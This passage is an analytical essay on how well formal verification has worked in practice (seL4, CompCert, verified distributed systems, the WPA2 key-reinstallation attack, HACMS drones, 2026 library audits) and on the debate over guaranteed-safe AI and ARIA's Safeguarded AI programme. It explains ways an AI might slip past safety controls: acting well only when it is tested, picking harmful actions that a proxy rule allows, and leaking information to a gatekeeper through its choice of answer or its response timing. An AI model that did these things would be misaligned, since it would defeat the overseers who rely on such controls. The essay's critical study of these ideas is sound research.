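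$$R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s') \text{ for some } \sigma'.$$

For every step the C program takes, the specification allows a matching one. As with Bell and LaPadula's rules, checking single steps covers runs of any length. The proof also allows for any behavior by the programs that use the kernel, including malicious behavior. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or loops forever.

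A specification can allow more than users want. The most abstract specification of the seL4 kernel lets it choose any program that is ready to run. A kernel that always chose the same program and never ran the others would satisfy it. A second, more detailed specification requires the kernel to follow priorities, and Klein and colleagues proved that the C code meets both.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They also relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that clear the processor's caches. On a slide, they advertised "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply".

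Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. This comparison overstates the advantage of proof, because the students weren't searching systematically and the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Still, designing for proof led people to examine this code more closely.

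The verified kernel also lost little speed. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel, although the proof didn't yet cover the fast route for messages. In the 1970s, a UCLA project simplified its kernel so much for verification that the kernel ran about ten times slower.

### What the seL4 team proved next

By 2009 the team had also proved that a model of seL4's access controls was secure, but hadn't connected the proof to the code. By 2013 it had proved that the C code, suitably configured, keeps information from flowing between programs that should be separate. The team had to modify the kernel to prove this property, a version of noninterference. Murray and Sewell (2013) reported that the security theorems now applied to the machine code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems,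 the group behind seL4, adds that the machine-code result holds only at moderate optimisation levels, and that faults may remain in the assembly code, start-up code and cache handling, which people have reviewed by hand.

The proof grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 480,000 by 2017, while the kernel stayed at roughly 10,000. The team seems to have used the published list of assumptions and missing properties to decide what to prove next. It would probably have stopped at functional correctness if easy proofs had kept its attention on one property.

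The information-flow proof doesn't cover leaks through small differences in how long the hardware takes. If two programs share a cache (a small, fast memory), one can fill it and then time its own reads to learn which parts the other has used. cnlelema's *Last Mile*, a set of notes on research into such leaks in seL4, cites earlier work in which attackers learned encryption keys this way. One defence it lists is cache colouring, which gives each program its own part of the cache. When the team later extended its machine-code proof to a 64-bit processor design, one of its members wrote on the blog microkerneldude that work on preventing timing leaks was continuing.

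The team therefore proved properties partly in order of difficulty, and got to timing late even though it was important. But people measured the timing leaks and tried defences without waiting for a proof.

### A compiler under random testing

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C into machine code, and most of it comes with a proof that the machine code does what the C program specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two versions printed 5 and a third printed 7, the compiler that produced the third was probably wrong.

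Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. CompCert had faults too. Six were in its unverified front end, which reads the C program. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than 0 or 1, apparently because it read −1 as a very large positive number. Two others came from the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The model omitted the limit because CompCert's developers expected a later tool to reject such numbers, which it did.

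In the middle of the compiler, where most optimisation happens, Csmith found faults in every compiler tested except CompCert, which was tested for about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in that part. CompCert optimises less than the others, which leaves fewer places for mistakes, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because Csmith found four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM even with optimisation switched off.

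A clean result covers only the kinds of program that the generator produces. Csmith, for example, produced no programs with recursion or decimal arithmetic. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that after Csmith had seemingly stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more.

Random testing found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

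### Bugs around three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay consistent when some of them fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems that had machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and tested for bugs that others had found in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs, and the table shows where. The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

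| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Several of the shim-layer bugs were serious. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data. Another Verdi bug appeared in code generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The proof covered the program's answers but not its memory use.

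IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to switch off the check for duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification, even though a repeated request to add 1 to a counter could then have added 2. The developers replied that they knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution. A worse problem was that if the prover crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that any program was correct, even one containing a plainly false statement.

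For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

The same sample gives some of the best evidence of selection. Of the 555 reported bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in protocols and 390 (70%) were in management tools and data storage. Yet the researchers who built the verified systems had concentrated on protocols, a famous and difficult problem. That may still have been a sensible choice, since a protocol bug can corrupt every copy of the data at once.

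A proof about the protocol alone would have helped less. In 2026, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, found bugs in several implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. The company agrees that code written without the specification would have had many more bugs.

### A secret key that Wi-Fi devices used twice

The attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, exploited a gap in a specification. Nobody seems to have designed WPA2 to be easy to verify, so the case shows the limits of proof more generally. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers proved that this key stays secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed how to break the encryption without learning the key.

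The phone combines the key with a counter to produce a stream of bits $k$, which it uses to scramble each message. The counter must never repeat under the same key. The attacker blocks the phone's last reply, so the access point sends its previous message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. Two messages $p_1$ and $p_2$ now use the same bits, and anyone who combines the encrypted versions can remove them:

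$$(p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ. An attacker who can guess one message can then read the other. The 2005 theorem was still true, but it didn't cover when the phone installs the key.

Vanhoef listed the proof, along with more than a decade without attacks, among the reasons the handshake had appeared secure. That suggests people read too much into the proof, although there is no record of anyone cancelling a test because of it. The first repairs were incomplete. A year later, PortSwigger, a security news site, reported that some manufacturers' fixes were flawed and that Vanhoef and a colleague had found a way around part of the official defence.

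Other researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker could exploit a repeated counter. The model reproduced the attacks when the fixes were left out, and the researchers proved that a large class of attacks was impossible once they were included. The work took about a year of one person's time, much of it spent understanding the standard. The original specification had missed the problem, but people could specify and check for it once they knew about it.

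### Drones that withstood professional attackers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested formal verification against professional attackers in its HACMS programme, which the British research agency ARIA later took as a precedent. DARPA gave the attackers six weeks with several vehicles and full access to their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one test, they took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

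Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language designed to rule out memory errors. They proved that the drone ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. They assumed that the hardware was correct and that the attackers had no physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The attackers had another six weeks to break in and failed.

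That result is weaker evidence for formal verification than it sounds. The original drone had no security at all, so checking who had sent each message would have helped a great deal even without a proof. The programme also did not compare the drone with one secured by ordinary engineering for the same money.

A second test provides better evidence. The team put seL4 on the mission computer and ran an unverified camera program in its own compartment. They gave the attackers complete control of that compartment on both the quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. One attack during a quadcopter flight destroyed the camera program, but the flight controls kept working. The attackers couldn't escape the compartment on either vehicle. This success depended directly on the kernel's ability to keep programs apart, which the seL4 team had proved.

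Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing carefully what to verify instead of trying to verify everything. As with the security kernels of the 1970s, a proof about a small kernel limited the harm that a larger, unverified program could do. Here, choosing a property that was feasible to prove extended protection. But it didn't make the camera program reliable, so it would have helped little if someone's life had depended on the camera.

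DARPA (2025) says the programme's mock attacks also identified weaknesses for the researchers to fix, so the proofs didn't replace testing. In August 2021 DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reports that they failed too.

### Audits in 2026

A recent dispute concerns libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another let a counter return to zero and repeat, much as in the attack on WPA2.

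The other four were in specifications and proofs. One involved ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. One step expands a compressed number $y$ of $d$ bits by rounding $3329y/2^d$ to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and rounding down:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The specification added 1,664 where it should have added $2^{d-1}$, so when $d$ and $y$ are both 1, it gives 2,496 instead of 1,665. The program used the correct formula. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports that the build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Another unchecked proof relied on the false claim that every 12-bit number fits in one bit. The project's documentation listed the affected modules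 as verified.

Bhargavan had written for Cryspen, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Whether these four count depends on what "verified" means. At least two were mistakes in the specifications of correct code. They show that people can't rely on a certificate without finding out whether anyone ran the proof, but not that a checked proof can certify a wrong program. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but the specification error is easy to confirm by arithmetic.

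A more established library, HACL*, has a better record. Bhargavan, who helped build it, says that people found errors in its specifications twice in nine years. They more often found bugs in its unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption library as in libcrux, but says the projects differed significantly in how well they documented their limits and ran their proofs.

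AI has also begun to write both the code and the proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean programming language and proof checker, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the result correct. kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 audit of that program, lean-zip. A central theorem was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs covered the compression format.

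The auditor had an AI agent run the program about 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified code that opens archives. The other fault was in the software that runs every Lean program. When a program requests $n$ bytes of memory, that software adds 24 to $n$. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the largest 64-bit number, the total wraps around to 23, and the program then writes far more data than the allocated space can hold.

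The absence of memory faults is due in large part to the Lean language, which prevents many of them without any theorem about compression. By June, Lean's version of the theorem had replaced the gigabyte limit with one the user chooses, so the proved property became broader here too.

Even the proof checker can have faults. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports that the failed disproof exposed an error in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and that the developers quickly fixed it. Other people have written separate checkers for Lean, so users can check an important proof with more than one.

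A proof can also go out of date. Axiom, describing its own AI auditor, reports a serious flaw in a financial network's software that appeared when programmers reorganised the code in June 2026. Part of the system had been formally verified, and a security firm had audited it earlier. Keeping a proof current can take a lot of work. One change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. Designing for proof may therefore discourage teams from improving their software.

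### Did proof draw testing away?

In the best-run projects, proof seems to have focused testing on the unproved parts. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that its proof assumes is correct. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that skips the verified code and tests the specification, the tools and the shim layer. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The components containing those bugs typically have only a few hundred lines, so testing them thoroughly should be much easier than testing a whole system.

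That benefit depends on someone doing the tests. Verdi's developers assumed that each request would always arrive from the network in one piece, which a simple test could have disproved. Bhargavan introduced a bug into libcrux fallback code that never ran on the modern machines used for testing. Proofs may have distracted people from ordinary checks in these cases, but small teams also miss such bugs without proofs.

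The auditor of lean-zip removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to the AI agent, worried that the agent would give up if it learned the program was verified. A second audit with the theorems left in would have been an easy way to test whether proofs make a tester less careful.

### Few systems and unusually good builders

Verified systems may have few faults partly because exceptional people build them. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They list eight verified systems and regard all but seL4 and CompCert as research prototypes. Most are small, and a team willing to spend years on proofs would probably write careful code anyway. Klein and colleagues found that planning for proof forced them to look for the simplest design, which would have prevented some bugs even if they had never finished the proof.

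Failed projects also tend to drop out of the comparison. The UCLA team completed 90% of its specifications but only 20% of its proofs in five person-years. Counting only finished proofs therefore makes design for verification look more dependable than it is.

Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods with the same effort. For seL4, the comparison would be with what 20 person-years of testing and review would have found. Nobody has run that experiment, and until recently it would have been prohibitively expensive. AI makes it more practical. The same agents could write two versions of a program, spend equal effort proving one correct and testing the other, and give both to the same auditors.

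## The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

The verified kernels and compilers had jobs that could be specified precisely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proofs about something much harder to specify, an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. ChatGPT's evaluators had several months to test it, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

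They also cite bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade. That is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers mostly rely on estimates and safety margins rather than proofs.

### Three parts, each with its own scale

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI gave a particular output. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier looks for a certificate that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the model, and nothing the AI proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval.

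In this kind of design for verification, people design the AI's surroundings, including which tasks it gets and what form its answers take. The AI itself can remain as hard to understand as today's language models, so the network needn't become worse at anything, whereas certified training can make it worse.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would give if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

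| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification (0–7) | The opinions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6) |
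| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | An automated search that would eventually cover every input (6) | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

The highest level on the world-model scale uses no world model, because the specification then holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The highest level on the specification scale is a complete account of everything people might want. This scale already reflects the worry that ease of verification will determine which properties get checked, since it places properties that are easy to formalise three levels below comprehensive ones.

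A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

After 1,000 steps, this is about 37% if the error rate $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if it is one in a million. No proof supplies $\epsilon$, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

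### A DNA order and three specifications

One of the paper's eight examples concerns making DNA to order. The specification is to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or other dangerous substances, and to accept beneficial ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. When a customer or an AI submits a sequence $s$, the verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model $M$,

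$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid s) \le b,$$

where $b$ is a deliberately low limit. If it succeeds, the proof is the certificate and the machine makes the DNA. Otherwise the machine refuses, even if the sequence is harmless.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the authors, had made a similar proposal earlier. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

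Nora Ammann, another co-author, proposed an easier specification in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It would check each protein that a virus could make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. This would require modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies and wouldn't cover a virus that attacks crops. Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond current abilities.

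In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro described an even easier version. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would contain no biology, showing only that the machine makes no others.

These specifications narrow towards what people can prove. But the last one doesn't necessarily reduce what people check, because the board still has to judge the biology and the proof stops an AI from bypassing the board. As with the security kernels, a modest proof could make a human judgement harder to evade, but it wouldn't improve a bad list.

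### Proofs about a model and the world it describes

Ammann's main opponent is Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann quotes Dickson's example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its software came with a guarantee against certain bugs, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely. Dickson adds that a model needs detailed data about the starting state of the world, which people often can't collect. And someone with a proof about a machine would still have to show that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described, with no hidden backdoor.

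Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without complete data about the starting state. Where people are unsure what will happen, the model can include a set of possibilities, and the proof must cover them all. Ammann calls this sound over-approximation. To establish the machine's identity, cryptography could tie a certificate to a particular system, provided people can trust the hardware.

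Suppose, for example, that a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and that in its world model a pedestrian can run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. At 10 metres per second the car needs two seconds to stop, in which time the pedestrian could cover 6 metres, so it must slow down whenever anyone is within 6 metres of its path. At 2 metres per second, that distance falls to 1.2 metres. The safety proof holds whatever the pedestrian intends to do, but a car that followed it would have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

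The share of safe systems that a verification rule rejects can grow quickly with the size of the system. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) tested a crude rule on small artificial models, accepting only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. The rule never accepted an unsafe model, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more refined rule would accept more safe models, but somebody would have to devise it and prove it sound.

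In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations of this kind are both feasible and non-vacuous. In the earlier talk, Hatfield-Dodds had argued that the proposal doesn't solve the safety problem but has "just moved it around", because people must now be convinced that the model matches reality. That is true, but moving a problem can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. If the world model is like the rules, people can inspect it even when they can't inspect the AI. The rules of a power grid may be simple enough for this, though those of politics probably aren't.

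Hatfield-Dodds also commented that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if its builders had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulator's error has no certified limit, so a monitor would be needed to detect when the real ball departed from the simulation.

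Research on learned world models gives each side some support. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which the error from a learned model's simplifications can be measured, which a proof would need. But Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

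### Harms that nobody has managed to write down

Dickson doubts that anyone will prove a chatbot will never misinform, and is even more sceptical of proofs that humans won't lose control of AI. A genuine photograph with a false date can mislead, so even a perfect test for forged images would miss some misinformation.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They warn that a proxy may match human judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it. Suppose one in every thousand possible actions is harmful but permitted by the proxy. An AI that considers 10,000 actions in search of the most useful one will come across about ten of these, and it may choose one if causing the harm helps with its task.

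Sanjit Seshia, another co-author, had already worked on tasks that resist formal specification. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that an object detector is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Seshia and others to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A requirement to keep a certain distance from people is much easier to state. The proof then needs an assumption about the detector, for example that it never misses a person for more than half a second. That assumption has to come from testing, so in this case a proof would give engineers a reason to test something specific.

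Ammann likewise wants specifications that rule out certain physical states instead of capturing human preferences. Engineers may not need to prove that an advanced controller is safe if they pair it with a simple backup controller. They can prove only that, after the next step or two, the backup could still return the system to safety. If the proof fails, the backup takes over. Repeating this short proof at every step can protect a system indefinitely, provided that the backup and the model are sound, so the easily proved property supports the important one instead of replacing it.

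Ammann accepts that this won't produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Other researchers have tried using AI to translate ordinary instructions into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that these translations usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance.

The survey supports Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann had expected AI assistants to help with all three, partly by producing surprising cases that a draft specification permits. AI has made proofs easier to produce, as the verified compression library showed, but checking a translation's meaning still requires someone who knows what the original instruction was for.

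### Human psychology and one-bit answers

Ammann says guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that people can no longer safely interact with directly, partly because such systems might exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it.

The proof about the car was possible because pedestrians have a top speed. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how far a message can change what someone believes or does. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would treat any message as able to cause any harm, so the verifier would have to block every message.

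The post contains part of an answer, though Ammann doesn't answer the question in that discussion. Suppose the verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If there are 1,024 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can convey ten bits, which adds up to 10,000 bits over a thousand tasks. Ammann suggests that engineers could limit this total where they can't prove uniqueness.

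Another commenter built on this by suggesting that people are safe from messages below some number of bits, $N$, and that AI developers should restrict use accordingly, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for $N$. An AI might also send information through how long it takes to answer, much as programs leaked secrets from 1970s kernels.

The idea replaces a property that nobody can specify with one that people can count, the number of acceptable answers. It would probably work for a mathematical question with a single answer. But most useful work, such as designing a bridge or writing a page of advice, has many acceptable answers. An engineer could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest safe bridge, but the verifier would then have to show that every cheaper design is unsafe. So the method protects people from manipulation mainly by excluding the tasks in which an AI would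 have the most choice over its answer.

### Guarantees for limited tasks

Hatfield-Dodds's most serious complaint in the comments on Ammann's post is that advocates change the scope of their claim. They discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but when they discuss importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments, but anyone who combines them may think the proofs will cover the systems that worry people most.

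Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and some research, but considers it less suited to problems that depend on individual people. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to something fairly general. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

The parties agree on more than their tone suggests. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and both Ammann and Omohundro reply that they propose to verify what the AI produces, not the model itself. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome AI tools that write verified software, but considers this no substitute for working on AI safety. Ammann thinks that secure software for power and water systems would itself reduce the danger from hostile AI.

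Proposals from 2026 mostly follow this narrower path. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving that an agent can reach only approved systems and that limits on copying data out always hold. It describes verification as a way to secure many vulnerable components, not to remove all risks. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies proofs to the software through which an AI agent acts. Every action has a fixed format, and the proof covers rules about those actions and the state of the system. Such a proof could establish that an agent can't email anyone outside a company, but not that its emails to colleagues are honest. The paper says that properties of the model's output need other methods.

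Blocking unsafe actions one by one may also achieve less than it seems to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which stopping most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and reports a similar pattern in two newer benchmarks. A developer who counted only blocked actions could therefore overestimate both the agent's safety and its usefulness.

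### How far the mathematical limits reach

Some critics argue that no amount of engineering could make such proofs complete. In a short paper at the AIES conference on AI ethics, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) gives two arguments against relying on specifications in software. One is that an AI can't efficiently check whether it has interpreted its own rules consistently.

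Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) contains the full proof. Each ambiguous term in a set of rules has two meanings, and constraints determine which meanings are compatible. For example, "helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Doing what users ask conflicts with not recording conversations, and correcting mistakes requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations are consistent. With $n$ terms there are $2^n$ combinations, and finding a consistent one is NP-complete, for the same reason that verifying a ReLU network is.

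The proof is sound but does little to undermine guaranteed-safe AI. The problem it concerns is NP-complete, so a solution is quick to check once found. In Omohundro's version of the gatekeeper, the AI has to supply a safety proof and the gatekeeper only checks it. If the AI can't find one, the gatekeeper refuses, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

Young also claims that a system can't be checking its rules completely if it answers complex questions quickly. But a company could check a fixed set of rules once, before release, and take as long as it liked. Young responds to such points by saying that attackers look for the worst cases. Although attackers can write confusing requests, they don't choose the rules.

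People most want to know which meaning was intended, and checking consistency doesn't settle that either. The example has five consistent readings, and nothing in the constraints shows which one the rule writers meant. Young acknowledges this and conjectures that checking for a single meaning is even harder than checking consistency. As a remedy, Young suggests writing separate principles that overlap as little as possible. This applies design for verification to the rules, and it could lead people to drop important principles because they conflict with others in complicated ways.

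The second argument uses information theory. Let $O$ be whether an action is really harmful and $I$ what the specification says about it. Young argues that if the concept of harm is at all ambiguous, then

$$I(O;I) < H(O),$$

where the right side measures the uncertainty about harm and the left side measures how much of it the specification removes. The general theorem gives only "less than or equal to". If a specification matched $O$ exactly, the two sides would be equal, however uncertain $O$ was beforehand. The strict inequality therefore depends on assuming that no specification can match, which is the point in dispute.

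Even if the assumption is right, a specification can prevent harm without capturing the concept. Suppose 50 of 100 actions are harmful, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given action is harmful. A specification that classifies 90% of the harmful actions and 90% of the harmless ones correctly removes 0.53 bits of that uncertainty but permits five harmful actions. A more cautious specification that forbids all 50 harmful actions and 30 harmless ones removes only 0.24 bits but permits no harmful actions. Young proposes the ratio of uncertainty removed to total uncertainty as a measure of alignment, which would rank the more dangerous specification higher.

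Pérez-Acle proves a more relevant limit. Even if the gatekeeper has unlimited time, no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a related limit that comes from how much information a single case can contain and doesn't depend on computing power.

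But Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can reject some safe programs and still work, if there is a machine-checkable set that contains every program it must allow and no forbidden ones. Difficult cases were rare among 2.2 million random programs, and every violation appeared within 128 steps. However, someone trying to defeat the test could write a program that delays its violation for as long as they liked.

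The limit favours some properties over others. Among very short programs, sound methods certified 98.2% as never performing a forbidden operation. For keeping a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. Pérez-Acle advises people who want certifiable rules to require something visible, such as calling an audit program before acting, instead of forbidding something for ever. Following this advice changes the requirement, because a program could call the audit program and then leak the secret. Pérez-Acle also offers two ways to keep the original requirement, by accepting only a conservative set of programs or by enforcing the rule while the program runs.

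### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

The deepest disagreement is whether a proxy can contain the harms people care about. Researchers could test this by writing and freezing a specification for one domain, such as controlling a power grid. Experts and capable AI systems would then search for actions that the specification permits but that independent judges consider seriously harmful. The researchers would also count the useful actions it blocks. If long searches found no such harmful actions and the grid still ran well, Ammann would have a strong case for grids. That result wouldn't carry over to persuasion, where somebody would first have to find a defensible value of $N$.

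Both sides say they want a mixture of methods, so they disagree less about whether to test than about where to put additional effort. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models and specifications to take less work over time, because developers can reuse them for new AI systems but have to repeat tests. Neither side has measured whether a partial guarantee leads people to cancel other checks. A company could measure this by giving a certificate to a randomly chosen half of its teams and recording which of their planned tests all the teams ran.

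The word "guaranteed" may affect the experiment's outcome by leading people to read too much into a proof. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, thinks the name is a misnomer because the approach adds imperfect layers of protection. To test whether the word has this effect, half the certificates could use it and half could list their assumptions instead.

Ammann's claim that explicit assumptions invite more scrutiny is plausible, and the team that built Digital's kernel found bugs by writing its specification. But an assumption can be public without anyone noticing that it is wrong. *Containment Verification* describes how part of a safety rule could be empty. The verifier would accept the proof and the automatic checks would pass, even though nothing was monitoring the danger. To test the claim, researchers could plant the same false assumptions in a formal model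 and in an ordinary written safety argument, then give auditors equal time to find them in each. Auditors would probably do well with the formal version if it were as short as the rules for an aircraft's collision-avoidance network. They might do much worse if it were 100,000 lines written by an AI.

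## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme chose to verify

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme tries to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it, and Ammann now runs it. ARIA published its plans before and after changing them, so readers can compare what it first meant to verify with what it later prioritised.

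### The plan of 2024

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and keep it within agreed limits. The most capable AI models would help experts build it by writing a mathematical model of, say, a power grid and searching for proofs that a controller was safe according to that model. Engineers would also retrain a capable model into a neural network with "high verifiability". This retraining is design for verification, much like certified training, and might have had similar side effects.

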